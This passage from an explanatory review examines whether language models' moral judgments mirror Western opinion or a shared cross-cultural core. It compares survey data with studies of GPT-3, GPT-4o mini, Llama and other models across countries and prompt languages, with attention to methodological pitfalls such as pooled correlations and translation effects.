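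Countries differ far more on some acts than on others. Pew Research Center's *In 25 country survey Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026) reports the share of adults in each country who call each of nine behaviors morally unacceptable. For homosexuality, the share runs from 5 percent in Germany and Sweden to 96 percent in Nigeria, and for abortion from 5 percent in Sweden to 93 percent in Indonesia. Extramarital affairs are the only behavior that at least half of adults condemn in every country, with shares from 53 percent in France to 92 percent in Indonesia and Turkey. Divorce divides these countries less than its frequent use as an example suggests, since majorities call it wrong only in India and Nigeria. In Kenya, the share fell from 59 percent in 2013 to 30 percent in 2025. Homosexuality and abortion are therefore better tests than divorce of whether a model reflects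 one culture's morality, at least in these 25 countries.

Vauclair and Fischer (2011), in *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?*, controlled for differences between individuals and for each country's level of development. They found that whether a culture values people as independent individuals or as parts of a group predicted attitudes to personal and sexual matters, but not to dishonest or illegal acts. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) describes the same contrast in views of sexual behavior, which people in WEIRD societies commonly see as a matter of personal freedom and people in more community-oriented societies may see as everyone's concern. If models repeat Western opinion, their judgments should differ greatly from opinion in non-Western countries on sex and family life, but only slightly on theft and cheating.

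### How a high correlation can hide a disagreement

Many studies reduce the comparison to one correlation across all the acts. The invented ratings below, on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, show what this can miss.

| Act | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Taking a bribe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Divorce | 7 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Homosexuality | 8 | 3.5 | 8 |

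The model's ratings correlate with Country A's at 0.99 and with Country B's at 0.96, because both countries and the model rate the crimes well below the personal matters. These correlations don't show how far the model is from Country B on divorce and homosexuality. On those two topics, its ratings differ from Country B's by an average of 4 points, compared with 0.5 points for Country A. The model's ratings of homosexuality are mostly favorable, though people in Country B mostly disapprove of it.

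Averaging the gaps instead of calculating a correlation would reveal the problem, but the average depends on which acts the researcher includes. Across all four acts, the model's average gap from Country B is 2.25 points. If we add two more crimes that both countries rate 1.5 and the model rates 1, the average falls to 1.67, even though the disagreement about homosexuality has not changed. It is safest to report agreed and disputed acts separately. The same caution applies to later work that calculates a correlation for each country across all topics, such as *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025).

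### GPT-3 on agreed and disputed norms

Ramezani and Xu were early to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the topic. Their models are now of historical interest: a version of BERT, three sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3. For the GPT models, they scored approving and disapproving endings to sentences such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" by the probability of the last word:

score = log [ P(last word of the approving version) / P(last word of the disapproving version) ]

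Each probability is conditional on the preceding words. If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.01 and "wrong" a probability of 0.02, the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. A positive score indicates a lean toward approval. The researchers averaged the scores from five pairs of phrases, including "morally good" and "morally bad". One pair, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", ends in the same word. For that pair, the formula compares the probability of "justifiable" after "always" with its probability after "never", but leaves out the probabilities of "always" and "never" themselves.

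They compared the scores with three sets of human ratings: the World Values Survey, Pew's 2013 survey, and ratings that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from English-speaking online workers. They also tried multiple-choice questions with GPT-3. The table gives the correlations.

| GPT-3 method | English speakers' norms | World Values Survey, no country named | World Values Survey, country named | Pew, no country named | Pew, country named |
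|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

GPT-3 matched the English speakers far better than it matched either survey. Ramezani and Xu attribute this to the model's English and Western training text. They also note that the English speakers mostly rated norms the world agrees on, such as not killing people, while the surveys contain more contentious topics. The tests differed in both the raters and the acts rated, so we can't tell from them which difference contributed more to the drop from 0.85 to 0.35.

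Arithmetic probably explains part of the drop too. The World Values Survey comparison used 1,028 ratings, nearly one for every combination of 19 topics and 55 countries. When the prompt names no country, the model has a single score for divorce, which is compared with about 55 national averages and can't reflect the differences between them. If half of all the variation in the ratings came from differences between countries on the same topic, even the best possible topic scores would reach a correlation of only 0.71. This limit doesn't apply to the English speakers' ratings, which give one number for each phrase.

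Naming the country removes the upper limit on the correlation, but on the World Values Survey it raised GPT-3's correlation only from 0.35 to 0.41. Its errors varied by topic. For countries outside the rich West, it rated abortion, suicide, political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable than survey respondents there did. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than respondents did. The errors on abortion and divorce understate a real difference between the two groups of countries. The error on wife-beating looks like a stereotype about people outside the rich West.

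### Whether models know which topics are disputed

The argument from pretraining assumes that a model learns how much people agree about an act as well as what they think of it. Ramezani and Xu tested something close to this by comparing, for each topic, how widely opinion varied between countries in the survey (the standard deviation of the country averages) with how widely the model's estimates varied when the prompts named the same countries. If a model has learned which topics divide countries, its estimates should vary more on topics where the survey averages vary more.

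On the World Values Survey topics, the models' estimates of how much countries disagree correlated with the actual disagreement for the BERT model (0.62), the smallest GPT-2 (0.58) and the medium GPT-2 (0.73), but not reliably for GPT-3. GPT-3's estimates implied that countries disagree more about stealing than about abortion, which is badly wrong. No model's estimates correlated reliably with disagreement on the Pew topics, but there were only eight topics, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance.

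GPT-3's mistake of treating theft as more disputed than abortion counts against the shared-core view, since a model that makes it has not learned which moral judgments cultures share. But both the successes and the failures on this test depended on the prompt's wording. When the sentence began with "People in Egypt believe" instead of "In Egypt", the medium GPT-2's correlation fell from 0.73 to −0.36, and GPT-3's correlation with countries' actual ratings on the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08. Because such a small change can reverse a result, the test is weak evidence of what the models had learned.

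Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 on the surveys, using sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." They held back some of the data to test whether the model could generalize.

| What the researchers held back (World Values Survey) | Fit before training | Fit after training | Fit with English speakers' norms after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
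| Eleven whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Four whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Before the training, GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' norms was 0.80, so the model became better at estimating opinion across countries but worse at matching the English speakers. The researchers describe this as a trade-off. Training on the Pew data had the same effect, and the correlation with English speakers' norms fell as low as 0.61.

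The gain on unseen countries is less impressive than it looks because the correlation is pooled across topics. A model that had learned only each topic's worldwide average would still rank terrorism below divorce in all eleven unseen countries and score well. It would have no such average for an unseen topic, and on unseen topics the trained model's correlation was only 0.51.

### GPT-4o mini in the languages of the surveys

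In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared moral judgments topic by topic, using 13 acts that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They put each question to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in every language that the surveys' interviewers had used. The prompts named no country, so the replies are the model's own judgments in different languages.

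They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of the interviews, so English answers count for 77 percent of Canada's score and French answers for 23 percent. Correlations with the surveys were highest for English-speaking and Western European countries.

The researchers then analyzed the acts statistically and found four groups. Within each group, the gap between people's judgments and the model's followed a similar pattern across countries.

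| Group | Acts | People's answers | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-civic acts | Wrongly claiming benefits, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Mostly disapproving, with some differences between countries | Near the bottom of the scale almost everywhere |
| Personal and bioethical matters | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much more accepting in WEIRD countries | Clustered in the range of WEIRD countries |
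| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Varied both within and outside the WEIRD group | More accepting than people outside the WEIRD group |
| Political violence | One question | Disapproving everywhere | Often mid-scale or extreme, with wide differences between countries |

The article contradicts itself about whether the model is more or less accepting than the public. Its appendix defines the deviation as the survey average minus the model's rating, so a negative number should mean that the model is more accepting. The passage on public order follows this definition. The passage on personal matters reports mostly negative deviations outside WEIRD countries, but describes the model there as more restrictive than local people. That description can hardly be right, because people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these acts than people elsewhere, and a model whose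 answers cluster in the WEIRD range must usually be more accepting than the public in other countries. The passage on anti-civic acts calls the deviations negative, but they should be positive because the model is plainly harsher than people are.

A model that was stricter about divorce than people in non-Western countries would count against the view that models reflect Western opinion. If we account for the direction of such differences, the results for personal matters support that view, and they do so on the topics where Vauclair and Fischer's findings would lead us to expect the largest lean. The answers still clustered around WEIRD opinion when the questions were asked in languages other than English.

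The result for anti-civic acts doesn't help decide between the shared-core and Western-opinion views, because people nearly everywhere disapprove of cheating. Acceptance of political violence is also low in every country surveyed, yet GPT-4o mini often gave it a middling rating. At face value, this is evidence against the shared-core view, but one vague question is weak evidence either way. "Political violence" could mean a mob attacking voters or an uprising against a dictator, and Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the phrase. A middling average may also come from a mix of very low and very high answers.

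### The shrunken distance between countries

Vicario and colleagues also measured how far apart countries are, both in the surveys and in the model's answers. The distance between two countries is the square root of the average squared difference in their ratings of the acts. For the invented Countries A and B, the differences are 0, 0, 2.5 and 4.5, which gives a distance of 2.57. If a model rates the four acts 1, 1, 8 and 8 in Country A's language and 1, 1, 7 and 7 in Country B's, the distance between its two sets of answers is only 0.71, so most of the difference between the countries is missing from its answers.

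With GPT-4o mini, the distances between WEIRD and other countries tended to shrink, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Personal and bioethical matters accounted for most of the shrinkage. A Danish user and a Bangladeshi user who each ask about abortion in their own language may therefore get more similar answers from the model than from their neighbors.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the design. The model has one set of answers for each language, so Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Morocco, where interviewers used only Arabic, all receive the same score. English answers made up 86 percent of Kenya's score, 81 percent of Singapore's and 55 percent of Nigeria's, which pulls those scores toward Britain's and Australia's regardless of what the model has learned about each country. Spanish similarly pulls Spain's score toward those of Latin American countries.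 A stricter analysis would leave out pairs of countries that share a language, but it would probably still find some convergence, since the answers on personal matters clustered across all the languages.

These are also results from one small model. The researchers chose its generation because so many people had used it, but a leading system of late 2026 might answer differently. The larger American and Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested also leaned toward American opinion on homosexuality and casual sex, which is some evidence that the main finding extends beyond the small model.

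### When agreed norms separate populations

However, the lean that Haslett and colleagues found doesn't neatly follow the division between shared and disputed topics. The question on wrongly claiming benefits contributed about as much to it as the one on casual sex, even though wrongly claiming benefits is a form of cheating, which should be a shared topic.

Rescaling each respondent's ratings to the same average may exaggerate the role of acts such as homosexuality and casual sex. Respondents who rate these acts higher than others do will get lower rescaled ratings on other acts, such as claiming benefits, even if their original ratings for those acts were the same as everyone else's. Comparing the unscaled ratings would show how much of the difference is real.

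On the moral foundations questionnaire, the models' lean toward American answers came mainly from care, the concern with not hurting others. Removing the care questions shrank the gap by about a third. Americans and the models rated care above the other foundations, while the Chinese participants rated it about as highly as the others. Concern for others' suffering is as good a candidate for a universal value as any, but societies can share it and still give it different weight, so a model could hold a universal value and weight it as Americans do.

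### Why the answers on cheating are so harsh

GPT-4o mini condemned petty cheating more severely than people in most countries do, and a shared norm alone doesn't explain why it was harsher. One possible reason is that the model always gives the most common answer. If most people in a country give dodging a fare a 1, the harshest rating, such a model will also give it a 1, even though a minority's higher ratings pull the national average up. The same tendency may explain models' exaggerated preferences in the Moral Machine.

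Coarse ratings could add to the effect. Ohio State University reports that in Matthew Grizzard's comparison of 60 situations, one model used only nine different ratings and the other 16, while people's ratings took 57 different values. Averages of many people's ratings take more values than a model's single answers, so the contrast overstates the difference. Still, the models gave identical ratings to situations that people saw as very different. A model that uses so few ratings may rate both fare-dodging and bribery at the bottom of the scale.

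Safety training is the explanation that matters most for the shared-core view. If a company trained its model to condemn anything that resembles a crime, the model's condemnation of bribery in dozens of languages might reflect that company's policy more than a norm it learned from the world's writing.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Powdthavee gave six leading models moral dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When the prompts named the issue directly, for instance by asking whether an informal payment to an official for a permit is acceptable, the answers varied between languages no more than they did on private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend. In a second study, some prompts described comparable situations without naming the issue, and the answers to these varied more between languages than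 the answers to private dilemmas did. Powdthavee suggests that words such as "bribe" trigger a trained response that is the same in every language and hides differences the models had learned from text. If so, the survey items would trigger the same response, because they name the acts directly.

The case is far from proven. His planned main test, which compared the vague prompts with the explicit ones, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The models' average ratings were about the same for both kinds of prompt, so naming the issue made the answers more alike without making them harsher. Answers to an explicit question about underreporting income also varied as much between languages as answers to any of the vague ones, mostly because of the Indonesian answers. His results are better evidence that training makes answers more similar across languages than that it creates the condemnation.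 Testing the same model before and after its later training would be more direct.

Even if training is responsible, the judgments may still reflect a shared core. A company may teach its model to reject bribery because people everywhere reject it. But the model's agreement with people across cultures would then be evidence about the company's choices, and would not support the claim that models pick up common norms from text.

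### Disagreement inside countries and inside the West

All these comparisons treat a country as having one opinion on each topic, which is least true of disputed topics. Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of American Protestants call homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 34 percent of American Catholics. In Greece, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women say the same.

People's opinions on different topics are also linked. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Comparing average answers misses these links. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and measured how far the links between a model's answers differed from the links between people's answers.

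One version of Mistral 7B came about as close to the American averages as Western countries are to each other, but its answers to different questions were linked very differently from Americans' answers. Its distance from Americans in these links was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ran from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). The model matched Americans on individual questions without resembling a population of Americans, as the no-population view would predict. The match on averages was also fragile, because the model's squared distance from them grew more than eightfold when Libovický had it always choose the likeliest next word instead of sampling among likely ones.

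Western countries also disagree with one another, and those disagreements provide a sharper test of the Western-opinion view than any comparison between the West and everywhere else. In the 2025 Pew data, 90 percent of Americans call extramarital affairs wrong, close to the figures for Indonesia and Turkey, but only 53 percent of the French do. Americans are unusually tolerant of marijuana, which 23 percent call wrong, compared with 59 percent of Swedes. Gambling is wrong according to 29 percent of Americans and 71 percent of Italians. A model that repeats American opinion should therefore be strict about affairs and lenient about marijuana and gambling, while one that follows Swedish opinion should object more to marijuana. None of these three topics is among the World Values Survey's 19 justifiability items, so researchers who rely on those items can't use this test to distinguish an American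 lean from a broader Western one.

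## Whether the verdict changes with the language of the question

A Swede who asks a chatbot about marijuana will probably write in Swedish and won't mention Sweden, so the language of the question may be the model's only hint of where the user lives.

The shared-core view predicts that a model will give the same verdict in every language on a norm that countries agree on. The simplest form of the Western-opinion view also predicts one verdict everywhere, so only questions that divide countries can distinguish the two views. A looser form predicts that answers will match local opinion better in languages that supply more training text. The no-population view predicts that answers will change between languages without following the opinions of the people who speak them. If a model instead answered as Danes do in Danish and as Bangladeshis do in Bengali, it would have learned many moralities,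 and none of the three views would describe it well.

In Vicario and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's answers on personal matters such as divorce mostly fell within the WEIRD range even in non-Western languages, as we would expect if models simply reproduced Western opinion. Studies using other models and other kinds of question have found that answers vary more with the language.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

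Jin and colleagues put their 460 dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. In each dilemma, the model had to choose which of two groups the car should save. They listed the groups in both orders, which cancels out any habit of picking one position. With every language and both orders, the full set has 98,440 prompts.

For each of the six contrasts between characters, such as humans versus pets, they recorded how often a model spared one particular side. This gives six numbers between 0 and 1 for each model. The model's misalignment score is the straight-line distance between these numbers and the human ones, as in Takemoto's studies. The largest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. A model would score 0.6 if it differed from the human figure by about 0.245 on every contrast. For humans versus pets, that could mean sparing the humans in about 55 percent of choices where people do so in 80 percent.

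Only Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was furthest from human preferences, mainly because its own were close to all-or-nothing. It spared the human over the pet every time.

Going by the Moral Machine's human figures, a model that chose at random would be about 0.5 away from people on species, number, age and gender combined, so a score just below 0.6 does not indicate close agreement. Most of the 19 models were no closer to human preferences than random choice would be, although many had strong preferences.

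The scores for individual languages are surprising if a model's morality is basically that of English speakers. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment score of 0.58 in English, worse than in Chinese (0.38), Hindi (0.51) or Arabic (0.54), though better than in Spanish (0.68). Scores for small languages covered much the same range, from 0.37 for Luxembourgish to 0.59 for Catalan. For most of the models, Jin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a language's misalignment score and its number of speakers. When they mapped the scores by country, alignment didn't closely follow economic development either. This counts against the view that models simply reflect Western opinion. If they did, alignment should get worse as countries become poorer and culturally more distant from the United States.

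It is not strong evidence against the looser form. First, the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text a language has. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but researchers usually class it among the languages with little training text. Second, a model that answered at random because it understood a language badly would still score about 0.5 or a little more, no worse than Llama 3.1 70B did in English. A model can therefore score equally in two languages even if it has real preferences in one and is guessing in the other.

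Jin and colleagues also sorted the languages into four groups by the similarity of Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. The first group includes English, Finnish and Chinese, the second German, Italian and Ukrainian, the third Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur, and the fourth Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. The model gave more weight to animals in the fourth group, while in the other three it always saved the humans. In the third group it was almost neutral between fit and unfit people. These groups don't resemble the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters that Awad and colleagues found among people, so they fit the no-population view best. But the sorting method divides any data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, so some of these groups may be arbitrary.

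Translating a question also rewords it, so some answers would change between languages even if the language itself had no effect. To estimate how many, Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma in each of 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language led to the same choice 81 percent of the time. If a model's choices in German and Swahili differed in 19 percent of dilemmas, rewording alone could therefore account for the difference.

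### The Moral Machine's own translations

The Moral Machine website had human-made versions of its dilemmas in ten languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) used these versions and the site's program to generate 6,500 dilemmas. Several models refused or gave unusable answers. Of the remaining seven, three chose more or less at random, and the other four were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.

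Vida and colleagues measured the typical gap between each model's AMCEs and the human AMCEs across all nine features. The three random models had gaps of 0.32 to 0.34. Gemini 1.0 Pro did slightly better, at 0.30. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did worse than the random models, at 0.37 to 0.39, and Llama 3 70B was far worse, at 0.67.

In the study by Vida and colleagues, Llama 3 70B favored pets over humans, fewer lives over more, lower-status people over higher-status people, and passengers over pedestrians. This is hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' study, where the same model was among the three closest to people. Vida and colleagues call the behavior immoral, but the model more likely misread the task, because all four preferences are the reverse of the human ones. The size of the gap between the model's preferences and people's also supports this explanation. A model with no preferences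 would differ from people by the full strength of their preferences, and a model with exactly opposite preferences would differ by twice as much. Llama 3 70B's gap was almost exactly twice that of the random models.

The prompt could easily have caused such a reversal. In it, the model was a self-driving car that had to choose scenario 1 or 2, and each scenario described whom the car would run over. If a model instead gave the number of the group to save, its answers would show the reverse of every preference. Jin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking whom the car should save.

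All four models changed their preferences with the language, but none reproduced the human clusters. In Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Gemini 1.0 Pro favored the young less than in the other languages, which matches people in the Eastern cluster, but Llama 3 8B favored them more. The margins of error were large for both models. Vida and colleagues also grouped the languages roughly, assigning each to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. Spanish was therefore the only Southern language, and French counted as Western even though Awad and colleagues placed France in the Southern cluster.

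### Whether answers move toward local opinion

Researchers have also used questionnaires to test whether changing the language brings a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak it. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) describes the early history. Schramowski and colleagues had searched for a "moral direction" in BERT, and Hämmerl and colleagues (2022) extended the search to models trained on several languages. They compared English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese, and found that the models' moral leanings differed by language but captured cultural differences poorly. The models also made mistakes with negation and longer sentences, so some of the differences were probably errors. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later showed that newer models' ethical reasoning also depends on the language of the prompt.

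Aksoy gave the current moral foundations questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two of the models. The Western languages are English, French, Spanish and Russian, and the others are Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese.

| Foundation | GPT-4o mini, Western languages | GPT-4o mini, other languages | Mistral NeMo, Western languages | Mistral NeMo, other languages |
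|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| Equality | 2.59 | 3.08 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| Proportionality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.43 | 2.83 |
| Loyalty | 3.67 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Authority | 3.59 | 3.81 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| Purity | 3.47 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.60 |

Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 both scored higher on every moral foundation in the Western languages. They probably use the rating scale differently in different languages, rather than giving every foundation more weight in French than in Farsi, so the raw gaps are weak evidence about the models' values.

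GPT-4o mini's scores are more informative because some rose and others fell. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) summarizes research finding that people in collectivist cultures tend to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o mini did rate authority higher in the non-Western languages, but it rated purity lower and loyalty slightly lower, so it wasn't simply adopting the values of the people who speak each language.

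Aksoy concludes that the models do not impose English moral norms on other languages, because their scores varied significantly by language. But in most of the follow-up comparisons, English differed significantly only from Spanish, and a model that carried English norms into other languages would produce the same pattern. Aksoy also compared the models with human respondents in six of the languages. The models matched people most closely in English and least closely in Arabic and Japanese, which fits the looser Western-opinion view.

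If the Western lean comes from a shortage of local text or skill, it should fade as models get better at a language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three from OpenAI. They told each model to imagine surveying a group of random people, without saying where those people lived, instead of asking for the model's own verdict. The topics came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The study compared the share of imagined respondents in favor of each topic with the real share in each country.

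Danish and Dutch make good test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. If a model learns about public opinion from text in the language, the opinions it gives to imagined Danes should resemble those of real Danes. If it learns from later training, which is mostly in English, they should resemble those of Americans. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. In Danish, three matched American opinion better than Danish opinion. None matched American opinion better in Portuguese, which has far more speakers.

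Gemma models with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages, but among OpenAI's models this held only in English. In Dutch, OpenAI's more skilled models matched local opinion less closely. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted the match better than its language skill did. The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4, so Rystrøm and colleagues were comparing poor matches. Many of the topics, such as work and the environment, were also not moral.

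Powdthavee tested whether models' answers in a language reflect its speakers' experience of corrupt or honest officials. If they do, the answers should differ most between languages whose countries have the most different institutions. For all 36 pairs of his nine languages, he compared the gap in the models' answers with the gap between the countries on indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom. For prompts that described a situation without naming the issue, the correlation was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

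In line with the idea, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali on dilemmas about extortion by the state and betrayal at work. But the idea doesn't explain why they were most lenient in Hindi, when Bangladesh scores worse than India on corruption, or why their Chinese answers were almost the same as their Danish ones, despite the very large institutional gap between China and Denmark. A link appeared when Powdthavee left Chinese out, but he decided to do so after seeing the data. The correlation for prompts that named the issue openly was 0.38 in his first study and −0.28 in his second, which suggests that the measure is too unstable to provide much evidence.

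### Different values or poorer understanding

A model may change its verdict in Urdu because it has learned something about how Urdu speakers judge, or because it hasn't understood the question. This ambiguity affects *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on two sets of English moral scenarios and their translations into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. One set was the large collection Hendrycks and colleagues built from English speakers' judgments. The models, all open and most of them small, agreed with the original labels most in English and least in Hindi and Urdu.

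Lower agreement with the labels in Urdu could mean that the models had picked up Pakistani opinion, since the labels are not Pakistani. But in Hindi and Urdu the models also failed more often to give a complete answer in the requested format, which suggests that they understood less. The answers in Chinese often resembled those in English and German, so the amount of training text may explain the pattern better than culture does. On questions of justice, however, the answers in both Chinese and Urdu differed from those in the other languages.

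The models' explanations look more like evidence of local morality. Using a larger model as a judge, Farid and colleagues found more appeals to duty and divine command in Hindi and Urdu, and more appeals to consequences and social agreement in English and Spanish. These differences match common descriptions of the two regions. But in another analysis, concern for sanctity, or purity, influenced the verdicts more in English than in Hindi or Urdu, which does not match those descriptions. The researchers attribute such mismatches to the training data and warn against treating the models' values as those of a community.

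*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's understanding separately from its values. It pairs each dilemma with a description of a character, and the model has to say how that character would judge. The right answer follows from the character's stated values, so the model's own opinion shouldn't matter. Three small models still scored 11 to 16 points lower in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. This gap must come largely from weaker reading or reasoning in those languages. It is probably smaller in the leading systems of late 2026, but researchers studying small models should rule out this cause before they treat a changed verdict as evidence of different values.

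### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

A model given a question in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by asking models to read a dilemma in one language and write out their reasoning in the other. They used 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas adapted to the same format. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged them in all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

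In one of these dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it read and reasoned in English but sided with them when it did both in Chinese.

The figures below are invented to show how the researchers measured each effect. Each is the percentage of dilemmas in which a model's verdict is that the writer was at fault.

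| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in English | 42 | 35 |
| Reads in Chinese | 39 | 31 |

Changing the language of the dilemma moves the figure by 3 points in the left column and 4 in the right, an average of 3.5. Changing the language of reasoning moves it by 7 points in the top row and 8 in the bottom, an average of 7.5. The real averages over nine models were close to these. For the Reddit dilemmas, they were 3.5 points for the dilemma's language and 7.2 for the reasoning language, and for the Chinese dilemmas they were 3.3 and 6.9. Models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4's figure moved by less than 3 points whichever language changed, while that of Ernie, a Chinese model, moved by more than 20 when its reasoning language changed.

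Li and colleagues found that changing the dilemma's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and in some models more. The effect of the dilemma's language can still look small in the averages because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If a change of language turns ten guilty verdicts into innocent ones and nine innocent verdicts into guilty ones, 19 verdicts have reversed, but the number of guilty verdicts falls by only one.

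Most models became more lenient when they read and reasoned in Chinese. This moved them further from the human verdicts in both collections, since nearly all of them were already more lenient than people. The human verdicts come from Reddit users in one collection and the answer key of a Chinese test in the other, not from a survey of either country.

Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly each moral concern, such as care or loyalty, predicted a model's verdicts. The concerns ranked in much the same order in all four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. So the models seem to have applied similar priorities less strictly in Chinese. The stability of these priorities, even as verdicts changed, is hard to reconcile with the idea that models apply a different morality in each language. It also counts against the stronger forms of the no-population view.

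The experiment has a serious confound. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, which assigns it an identity as well as a language. When they told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long, which may explain some of the leniency. Some of the Chinese models often ignored the instruction to reason in English. Among models that mostly obeyed, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the average, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

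Psychologists have found that bilingual people, too, often judge a dilemma differently in a foreign language, as Li and colleagues point out. In that language, people tend to be more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. They do this without changing cultures or losing their moral outlook, so a model whose verdict changes in Chinese hasn't necessarily done either.

In people, the effect depends on whether a language is native or foreign, whichever language it is. If English works like a model's native language, every other language should shift its verdicts in roughly the same direction. Li and colleagues compared only English and Chinese, so they couldn't test this. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't happen, at least in Llama 3.1 70B. That model's preferences in Chinese and Finnish resembled its English ones, while those in Georgian and Hungarian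 differed from the English ones in different ways.

### Machine translation as a rival explanation

Nearly all these studies rely on machine translation, and a bad translation could change the verdict by changing the question. If the Swahili version of a dilemma leaves it unclear who dies, the model's answer shows nothing about Swahili speakers or the model's values.

Skórski provides the most detailed evidence that moral content survives translation. He had Claude translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. People had already labeled the English posts by moral foundation, such as care or authority. He then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from either the English or the Polish text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers typically scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on the Polish text. A review of sample translations found no problems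 in about 95 percent of posts, though Claude itself did most of the review. Slang, vulgarity and dialect caused the most trouble.

This makes it unlikely that translation routinely destroys the moral subject of a text, but it doesn't show that the verdict would stay the same. A translator who turns "she refused to help" into "she was unable to help" keeps the sentence about care but changes whether she is to blame. Skórski also tuned his instructions to a capable 2026 model for one well-documented language, while Jin and colleagues used Google Translate for 107 languages and had online workers check the translations in only 44 of them.

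Comparing translators is a more direct test. Li and colleagues first translated their dilemmas with language models, then repeated the experiment with Google Translate. The language of reasoning again had about twice the effect of the language of the dilemma (2.3 times, compared with 2.1 before). A quirk of one translator therefore can't explain their main result. Translation quirks are unlikely to explain the effect of the reasoning language anyway, because the researchers kept the dilemma's text fixed when measuring it.

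Even a perfect translation of a scenario could make models look more Western than they are. Lee and colleagues point out that an American scenario set at Thanksgiving or in a branch of Wendy's remains American in Korean or Hindi. A model that gives an American verdict on it may be judging the events by the standards of the place where they happen, as a Korean reader might. Lee and colleagues adapted their scenarios instead, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean company such as Naver, and had native speakers check the results. But the Korean and English versions then describe different events, so a difference between the verdicts may come from the facts rather than the language. Trolley problems largely avoid both difficulties because their characters, such as a child, a dog or a pensioner, need little adaptation.

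### Lessons drawn from stories

Verdicts and ratings limit a model to a few possible answers. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, instead asked an open question by requesting the moral of a story. They had plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, translated so that every summary was available in 14 languages. Three people in each language group wrote a moral for each story, which produced 588 human answers. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task.

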